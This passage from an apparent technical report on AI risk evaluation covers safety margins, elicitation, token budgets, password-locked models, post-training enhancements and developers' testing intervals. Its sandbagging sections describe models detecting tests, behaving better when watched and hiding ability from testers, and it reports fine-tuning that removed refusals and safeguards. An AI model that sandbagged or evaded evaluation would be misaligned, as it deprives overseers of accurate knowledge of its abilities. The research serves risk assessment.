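A tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had chosen the lower cap because without it the models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. That choice is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a developer that took the 2-hour figure as the model's limit would underestimate it by a factor of about seven.

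*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and eventually a plateau for models from every release period it covers. AISI's results are consistent with this, since the plateau comes very early in medicine and beyond the tested range in hacking. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A developer therefore can't assume that a plateau found in one field applies to another.

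MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation in use to perform equally well. Testing a model with 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million would therefore lower its measured performance about as much as cutting its training computation 8.5-fold. This figure is rough because the ratio varies between tasks, but it is larger than Anthropic's sixfold margin.

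The Frontier Model Forum suggests that, for a modest upgrade, a developer may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation. This looks unsafe for token budgets, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually solve harder tasks, and solve them more reliably, at large budgets. An allowance measured on an older model will therefore tend to be too small for a newer one.

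### Fine-tuning and hidden ability

When better prompts, more tools and more tokens no longer raise the model's score, a tester can fine-tune it on correct examples of the task. If the score jumps after only a few examples, the model probably had the ability already, because a few examples can't teach much.

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose real ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show their full ability when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password and measured how close they came.

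On tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity, and when they came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the ceiling however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude.

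*Reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, recovered most of the ability in coding. It worked badly in mathematics when the locked model started at such a low level that it produced hardly any correct answers to reward.

Later experiments are less encouraging. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built two kinds of model with hidden abilities. One was password-locked, and the other was trained with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal activity on chosen topics. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several recovery methods on both kinds, using a base version of Mistral and a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the accuracy they reached, in per cent. Results for the training methods are averages over five runs.

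| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

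Attention heads are components that carry information between parts of a text. Niyigaba and colleagues sorted them into groups whose activity tends to vary together, and chose the heads that lost the most links to the rest of their group when a model underperformed. Their method gave the most consistent results, but no method was best in every case. Fine-tuning, the most successful method in the 2024 experiments, did worse than plain prompting on the locked models. The small number of examples may partly explain this, since the benchmarks were multiple choice and some training runs used as few as four. The easy success of prompting is not very reassuring, because Greenblatt and colleagues had cautioned that they made no special effort to lock their own models against it.

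Fine-tuning was also erratic. On the locked base model, results averaged 28% but varied by about 17 points from run to run, so a tester who trained the model once could easily have got 11% or 45%. It makes sense to try as many methods as resources allow, repeat the training, and keep the highest score after confirming it on fresh tasks.

### When a model recognises the test

METR wrote in early 2026 that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. It added that capable models may also adjust their performance on other kinds of test. METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch deliberate underperformance.

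Knowing that it is being tested doesn't by itself lower a model's score, but the model may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could. A tester can look for mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning, or compare its results on an obviously artificial task and a realistic version. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds two further signs: a score below the trend set by earlier models, and failure on easy tasks when the model solves harder ones. Neither sign helps much with an ability that nobody knows how to predict.

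Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can spot sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly.

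Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training against refusals did not, nor did training on tasks where the model wasn't holding back. The 2024 experiments had more mixed results. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even some with a different password, but fine-tuning on a subject that had never been locked did little. The safest training examples therefore come from the kind of task the developer is worried about.

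The single correct answer sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why detection remained so hard. This matters less for a safety margin, because the developer needs to know how well the model can perform. Someone who steals the weights can also fine-tune them, and it makes little difference to that person whether the extra points come from hidden ability or quick learning.

### Can a test give an upper bound?

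Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be, and methods such as Project Naptime have taken an unchanged model from near-total failure to success. They add that a model that narrowly lacks several of the skills a task requires might learn them while working on it.

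As a claim about every method that anyone could use, this is right. But a developer that worries about misuse needs a narrower bound, on what its likely attackers could get out of the model. Write *A* for the methods that those attackers would use and, as before, *T* for the methods that the tester tried. If the testers are better at this than the attackers,

best score over *A* ≤ best score over *T* = test result

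If testers can draw more out of a model than attackers can, the test result is an upper bound on what those attackers can get from it, even though it is still a lower bound on the model's real ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, but they doubt that current tests achieve it and note that testers lose their advantage if the weights leak.

Redwood Research argues that a red team's results can bound what attackers could get from a model, if the model and the available methods stay fixed over a short period. Whether the bound holds then depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member would probably be more skilled. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the red team can rerun the test with it, but this works only while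 the developer controls the weights and can respond to the new result. The bound fails against a state with its own specialists.

The comparison should also account for testers spreading their effort over many tasks, while an attacker may care about only one. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five runs at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. An attacker with the same money could make 355 attempts on a single target. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, five runs will usually all fail, but 355 attempts will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. To match a realistic attacker, testers should therefore choose a few of the most dangerous tasks and try each one hundreds of times. If the attacker would know at once whether an attempt had worked, the tested model should get the same feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25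 points when the model was told which ones were right and only 9 when it wasn't.

Setting a bound on what a model can do is harder when the model might act against its developer's wishes, because the attacker is then the model. According to Redwood Research, the developer can either argue that the model isn't sandbagging, or train the sandbagging away and argue that the training worked. When Redwood published its post, it thought models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging, but METR's more recent observations about test awareness make that a poor assumption now.

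The second route needs training tasks on which the model would also hold back, people who can recognise or demonstrate good work, and training that actually removes the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' results support the idea that training can remove it, though only for models that researchers had deliberately taught to underperform. The need for good examples is a more serious problem because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can write correct examples of an attack that no human has thought of. The 2024 finding about weak examples suggests that if testers use inferior ones, the score will rise but stop well short of the model's real ability.

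A developer can defend an upper bound on misuse by a named class of attacker, for a limited time, provided it keeps the weights secure. It can't yet defend such a bound for a model that is more capable than its testers and may be deliberately underperforming. When it publishes a margin, it should say which attacker it considered and how much money, skill and time it assumed that attacker had.

### Estimating what is left

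The easiest way to estimate the remaining shortfall is to measure how fast the score is still rising as the tester puts in more effort. The tester starts with the model as shipped, then switches to a low-refusal version, improves the prompts, improves the scaffold, fine-tunes the model and finally raises the token budget, making one change at a time. After each change, the tester plots the best score so far against the total effort.

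Take the developer from earlier, with an action threshold of 40 and a capability of concern at 60. Suppose three successive weeks of work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning add 4 points, 2 points and 1 point. If each further week added half as much as the one before, all the remaining weeks together would add one more point. In general, if each gain is a fraction *r* of the previous one, the amount left is

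last gain × *r* / (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.8, the remaining shortfall would be four times the last gain. This estimate covers only gains from more work of the same kind, because a new idea like Project Naptime can break the pattern.

Token budgets allow a better estimate, because the tester can look back at each run and see when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the largest budget tested, *B*, as

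*g* = (score at *B* − score at *B*/2) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose the model scores 31 at 5 million tokens and 34 at 10 million. The slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. An attacker who could afford 100 million tokens per attempt would then get about 44 out of the model, or 45 if the tester extrapolates in log-odds. The measured 34 is below the action threshold, but the projected score is above it.

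The slope is also subject to chance error. If the test consisted of 200 runs, the three extra points came from six runs that succeeded between 5 million and 10 million tokens. If the runs are independent, a 95% upper bound on six successes is about 12, which doubles the slope to 20 points. Adding the one point left over from the weekly work brings the allowance for under-elicitation to 21 points, more than the entire 20-point margin. The developer should run the larger test if it can, rather than rely on this extrapolation.

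Even a flat curve needs a lot of data to support it. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when the slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the slope is that low takes about 1,000 runs with no new successes in the second half of the budget. With 200 such runs, the slope could still be as high as 5 points.

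The curve can also flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, or because the tester is increasing the wrong kind of effort. On HealthBench, larger token budgets improved results very little. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens between ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of tasks that models solved rose from 50% to 78%. A tester should check for a plateau in each kind of effort, including the number of attempts.

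None of these slopes can reveal an ability that the whole procedure fails to reach. To estimate how much ability the procedure misses, the developer can make a password-locked copy of its own model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, and give it to testers who don't have the password. If the copy scores 10 when locked and 50 with the password, and the testers bring it up to 42, they have recovered 32 of the 40 hidden points, or 80%. An ability that the model hides without being trained to may be harder to recover than one that researchers locked on purpose, so the developer should treat 80% as the most it can expect to recover.

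## Allowing for improvements made after the assessment

An allowance for under-elicitation covers only the methods that exist on the day of the test. A developer needs a separate allowance for later *post-training enhancements*, which are improvements to a model after its main training, such as a better scaffold or another round of fine-tuning. The size of this allowance depends on who can modify the model, what resources they have and how long they have to work on it.

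### Who can modify the model, and for how long

| Access | Who can modify the model | What they can change | Can the developer still respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Any user | Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Yes |
| Hosted, with customer fine-tuning | Any user, and customers who fine-tune | The same, plus the weights of a copy that the developer keeps | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone the thief gives a copy to | Everything | No |
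| Openly released weights | Anyone | Everything | No |

Users of a hosted model don't have its weights, so the allowance only has to cover improvements made in the time the developer needs to notice a new method and respond. For this reason, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers that monitor how people use their models may need a smaller buffer.

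When a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can make some of the changes to a model that someone who had stolen its weights could make. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama-2, an open one. Developers can screen the fine-tuning jobs that customers submit, but the automated auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught only 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

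The developer has no such controls over stolen or released weights, and an attacker can delete the code that blocks misuse, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes of open models. Good security can reduce the risk of theft, but after an open release strangers will certainly have the weights. They are also likely to modify the model, since being able to do so is part of its appeal. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and told customers that they could adapt it with their own data. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65, ahead of the previous generation of closed models (55 for GPT-5.5 and 41 for Opus 4.8) and behind the current one (85 for Opus 5.5).

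The same weights can therefore need a small allowance while the developer hosts them and a much larger one after the developer publishes them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing again whenever the form of release changes, instead of relying on the earlier assessment.

An attacker's resources are harder to describe than their access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to specify these before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. That would stop a developer from assuming a weaker attacker after seeing a worrying result.

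An attacker may not need much money to improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting level, using eight hours of computation on an H100 (a high-end AI chip) and no outside help. They argue that a test should consider everything an attacker could try within a fixed computing budget.

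### Converting an improvement into training computation

To compare enhancements that researchers have measured on different tests, Davidson and colleagues use the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* scores *p*, and the enhancement raises its score to *p\**. If the plain model would have needed computation *C′* to reach *p\**, then

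compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

They reviewed published results on five types of enhancement. Most of the gains are lower bounds, because they come from cases where a smaller model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. The table gives one example of each type.

| Type | Example | Gain | One-off cost (share of training) | Running cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
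| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

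Most of the enhancements gave a gain above 5, and many gave a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A single such technique could use up the sixfold margin that Anthropic adopted in the same year.

One of their cases shows how the conversion works. Researchers had trained a model to check solutions to mathematics problems, and found that marking every step of its practice examples, rather than only the final answers, raised the score by about 8 points. A model with 200 times the training computation scored 20 points higher, 72% against 52%. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of computation, 8 points are worth

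200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the better feedback did as much as an eightfold increase in training. If the 8 points took the model from 52% to 60%, using log-odds instead of points gives a factor of about 7.

The result depends heavily on how much extra computation helps with that test. If 200 times the computation had raised the score by only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to multiplying computation by 200^(8/10), or about 69. A very high gain can therefore mean that larger training runs help little with the task, rather than that the enhancement is powerful. For many scaffolds the measure doesn't work at all, because a bare model that can't run code or browse the web will fail the task at any size.

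Some of the figures are also too high. The gain above 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which made adding computation look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, and an eighth gave no meaningful result. They also expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so two gains of 5 would probably produce a total gain of less than 25.

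Developers now apply most of these techniques before they test a model, so the figures can't serve as an allowance for a model released today. They do show how much people improved existing models in a few years. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2022 researchers had given it a web browser, added a checker for its mathematics, and trained it to follow instructions.

### What a small team added to GPT-4

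In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an experiment on how much a model improves with modest extra work. It built agents on several versions of OpenAI's models and gave them 195 tasks from 12 families, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points) in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6) in the same scaffold.

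METR then added its own improvements. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, gave the agent tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose another 8 points to 38% (±6), but this gain was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. In log-odds, the gain was nearly six times as large as METR's own contribution. A developer that tested only the raw model would miss nearly all of this improvement. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

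A developer setting a margin should consider how large the 8-point gain could plausibly be. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the 95% upper bound on the gain is about 13 points. A rise from 30% to 43% is 0.57 in log-odds, about 70% of the width of a margin from 40% to 60%. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a small team could use up most of such a margin.

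METR gave several reasons why its figures might be too high. It picked tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of their tasks, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. With better prompts, that model would have scored more than 5%, and OpenAI's contribution would look smaller.

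METR's reasons why the figures might be too low matter more here, because most of them concern gains an outsider could add. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have done less to improve those abilities, leaving more easy gains for someone else. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, whereas someone who stole the weights could do more. It had not tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. METR had also tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have done worse than it could. That would widen the gap between the two models and make any enhancement look small by comparison.

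### Reasoning models and self-written scaffolds

About six months later, OpenAI introduced o1, the first *reasoning model*, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much this kind of training improved performance. Epoch, a research group, fitted a curve to the scores and training computation of earlier OpenAI models, and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1 on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computation by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation.

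A factor of ten is large compared with what METR's team had achieved. On the example test, where each doubling of effective compute adds 0.3 to the log-odds, a tenfold gain would add 1.0, which is more than the margin from 40% to 60%. METR's finding that further gains were hard to get was true of the techniques available in early 2024, but a single new idea overturned it.

The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which reasoning models came from which earlier ones, and had few data points for its curves. About half of the gain comes from the training and half from the model thinking for longer. A tester can capture the gain from longer thinking during the assessment by allowing a large token budget, but only if the model has already learned to use one. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, so the allowance should differ from field to field.

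Post-training is also no longer a small addition to a finished model. An article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model. Heavier post-training could leave outsiders fewer easy gains, since the developer has already put substantial resources into finding them.

A model's main training may also limit how much it can be improved after the assessment. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples was enough to match the reasoning of o1-preview. It argues that this worked because the ability was already in the weights, and that no post-training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in its main training. Similarly, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the performance of chess-playing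 language models after reinforcement learning was predictable from how well they had learned to predict text beforehand.

If dangerous abilities followed the same pattern, a developer could forecast the most that later training would add, even before anyone had invented the training method. They may not, because a computer can check every move in chess but not every step of most dangerous work, and because a scaffold can search the web for information that the weights lack. The 1,000 examples are also a warning that reaching a ceiling can take little data once somebody knows how.

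Models can now write better scaffolds for themselves, so an attacker may no longer need the skill to build one. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models revised their own scaffolds, or harnesses, and improved on all three benchmarks. GLM-5, an open-weight model, made the largest gain, rising from 44.4% to 85.0% on one benchmark with the model, tools and budget unchanged. That is an increase of almost 2 in log-odds, more than twice the margin from 40% to 60%.

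Other experiments found much smaller gains. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their scaffolds after playing five puzzle games. Their scores rose by an average of 8.4 points on those games, but by only 2.8 on 20 games they had not practiced on. Of the 27 runs, nine gained at least five points on the new games and three lost at least five. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna lowered its own score by 9 points by repeatedly deleting parts of its history that it needed.

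The average gain understates the danger because an attacker can try several scaffolds and keep the best. In the puzzle-game experiment, choosing the version that did best during practice raised the average gain on new games from 2.8 to 4.5 points, although the researchers devised this rule after seeing the results. The allowance should therefore reflect the better runs, and should be larger for a stronger model.

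Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast these gains grow. Eli and Joel, who were working on risk assessment for SaferAI, extended the 2023 analysis to look for a trend. They concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on how enhancements combine and how they affect dangerous abilities. A developer could begin by retesting one of its older models with current methods and comparing the new score with the original.

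### Two ways to write the allowance into a policy

Anthropic's 2023 framework defined a model's capabilities to include whatever it could do after enhancements costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". By March 2025, the framework instead required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

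The 1% rule is the easier of the two to check because it sets a budget that a tester can spend. But it covers only the best techniques that Anthropic knew of at the time, so the sixfold margin has to allow for later inventions. The rule also excludes expensive methods, such as fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, which cost about 10% as much as the original training, and reasoning training, which may have cost up to 20%. The wording leaves unclear how to count an agent like LATS, which needs no training but costs 80 times as much to run.

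The budget is also a poor measure of an attacker's means because it depends on training cost. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so the rule would allow $500,000 for enhancements. For a model that cost $5 million, it would allow only $50,000, even though the same attackers might have the same money to spend on either model.

In its 2025 wording, Anthropic defined "widely accessible" techniques as those that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. It accounted for the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it in the months after the test. It also asked staff for informal forecasts of how much elicitation would improve before the next full assessment, and acknowledged that such effects are very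 hard to estimate.

This test excludes surprising advances, but it doesn't define how large or unexpected an advance must be to count as one. It also excludes anything that only a well-funded group or someone with inside knowledge could do. Both exclusions matter. In early 2024, for example, a developer could have ignored reasoning training on either ground, because it would have been a surprising advance and OpenAI kept the method confidential. Once 1,000 examples were enough to reproduce much of the effect, a moderately resourced group could use the technique.

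Both wordings assume that the developer will test again soon, so neither suits an open release. Anthropic has since changed that part of its policy too, replacing the old trigger for a full assessment with a risk report every three to six months, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to developers' frameworks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) adds that developers' frameworks still tie reassessment largely to new training, so a better scaffold for an old model may not prompt a reassessment.

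### Fine-tuning a model for the worst case

A developer can measure part of the allowance directly by doing what an attacker would do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before the company released the models' weights in August 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, suitable training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, but could not train such a model from scratch.

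They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

Biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, despite training data aimed at that skill.

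In hacking, fine-tuning made almost no difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within chance error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Other elicitation methods added at most four points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too soon. A developer that measured the allowance in only one of the two fields and applied it to the other would have been badly wrong.

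OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its o3 model because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for stronger safeguards. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and worse on the rest, and it was no better at hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded the model had not reached High in either field. The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion but doesn't give a margin, because it doesn't show how far below High o3 was.

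OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models as a whole more dangerous, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This comparison is a weaker safeguard than a fixed threshold, because if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers must also consider absolute risk. Anthropic had ruled out the comparison in 2023, reasoning that another company's dangerous model does not make its own acceptable.

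The attack could also have been stronger. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. They also did not add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which an attacker might do.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would measure only what attackers could do with the methods of August 2025, so the allowance for an open model should cover at least the measured gain. If someone outside OpenAI had been able to run the same experiment on GPT-4o when it came out in May 2024, they would have missed reasoning training, which arrived four months later.

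## Setting the interval between tests

A developer that has allowed for later improvements to its current model also has to allow for its next model, which nobody measures until the next assessment. The safety margin therefore has to be wider than the capability growth that can happen between assessments.

### The growth a margin has to cover

The worst case is again a model that scores just below the action threshold. Write *G* for the largest factor by which effective compute could grow before the next assessment, and *M* for the margin, expressed as the same kind of factor. By the time of the next test, the developer could have a model that is *G* times past the action threshold. That model is below the capability of concern only if *M* is larger than *G*. If other errors, such as weak elicitation, could be worth a further factor *E*, the rule becomes

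*M* ≥ *G* × *E*

and the room left for those errors is *M* / *G*.

On the example test, where each doubling of effective compute adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the margin from 40 to 60 corresponds to about a 6.5-fold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model scores 39. If effective compute grows fourfold before the next test, its successor will score about 54, which is close to the danger threshold of 60 but still under it. If effective compute grows ninefold, the successor will score about 62, and the developer will have had a dangerous model for some time without knowing it.

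A developer can increase *M* / *G* by testing more often or widening the margin. Testing at every twofold increase instead of every fourfold increase doubles the ratio, and so does doubling the margin. More frequent tests take more staff time and computation, while a wider margin causes more false alarms because the developer has to strengthen its safeguards for models that are further from being dangerous.

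### Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold margin

The clearest published use of this rule is in Anthropic's 2023 framework. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold margin, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. That left a factor of 1.5 (6/4) for all other errors.

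Training that continues during a test uses up some of this room. If a run has gone on at a steady pace for 60 days and the test takes another 14, then by the time the result arrives the model has received 74/60, or about 1.23, times as much computation as when the test began. This reduces the remaining room to a factor of about 1.2.

Under the two schedules together, Anthropic could have nearly quadrupled its effective compute between tests and also gained almost three months of new scaffolds and tools. Those tools would have used up the whole factor of 1.5 if they were improving models by more than about fivefold a year, since 1.5⁴ is roughly 5. A new technique like reasoning training, or a tight token budget in the test, could alone have required a margin several times as large.

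Anthropic expected to become stricter as models grew more dangerous. It suggested that higher safety levels might need a more conservative margin, or a test at every doubling of effective compute, which would have left a factor of three.

Anthropic had trouble showing that the sixfold margin existed. In October 2024 it reported that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. Staff could not confidently predict a margin with the company's techniques, so they had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk for the time being, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that it might need quantitative predictions later.

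The new framework, adopted the same month, dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results, along with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic explains in its current policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the margin should be.

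Anthropic also extended the calendar interval from three months to six. The latest round of tests had finished three days late, and staff had used the delay to improve their elicitation. More generally, the company found that testing every three months meant putting frequency ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

Lengthening the interval from three months to six can be sensible. If new tools and fine-tuning methods are worth a factor of *k* over three months, they are worth *k*² over six, so the margin has to cover an extra factor of *k*. The longer interval is worthwhile if the added time lets testers uncover more hidden ability than that. At fivefold a year, *k* is about 1.5, and a better token budget alone could uncover more. But the benefit depends on staff using the time for better elicitation, and once Anthropic had withdrawn the figure for the margin, nobody outside the company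 could check whether the new interval fitted within it.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, relies on risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

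Two exceptions shorten the gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These triggers depend on the model's capabilities or risks, which is an improvement on a fixed date. However, the policy doesn't quantify "significantly", and the 30 days start when the company makes its determination, not when staff begin using the model.

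*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the rewritten policy by the research centre GovAI, praises the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is a reasonable defence of dropping a margin that Anthropic couldn't demonstrate, but capabilities can still grow just as much between two reports.

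### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme in 2024, with less room for error. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before it was within a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a critical level. *M* and *G* are both six, so *M* / *G* is 1, which leaves no room for error. A model that narrowly failed the warning tests could reach the critical level just as the next round began.

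The company may have meant the word "confident" to cover some of the missing margin. If it allowed for measurement error when it chose the tests, a model would usually pass them at a distance of more than six. But the framework gives no figure for this. It also doesn't allow for both kinds of growth at once, although a developer can scale up a model and improve its fine-tuning in the same three months.

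The version that Google DeepMind published in April 2026 contains no number for the interval or the buffer. The company may base its alert thresholds on test results, expert judgement and other information. It does a full assessment of each new frontier model before the first external release. It repeats the full assessment for later versions of that model only if they are materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. The company can also test more often or change an alert threshold if progress seems too fast for the buffer.

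This approach handles uneven progress better than a fixed schedule does, because a large improvement can prompt a new assessment at any time. However, *G* may now be the whole difference between one generation of models and the next, which is hard to predict. The company can set the right alert threshold only if it has forecast that difference. It publishes neither the forecast nor the buffer, so outsiders cannot work out *M* / *G*.

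### What happens to a calendar interval when progress speeds up

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*^(*t*/12) in *t* months. The longest interval that satisfies the rule, in months, is therefore

*t* = 12 × ln(*M* / *E*) / ln *g*

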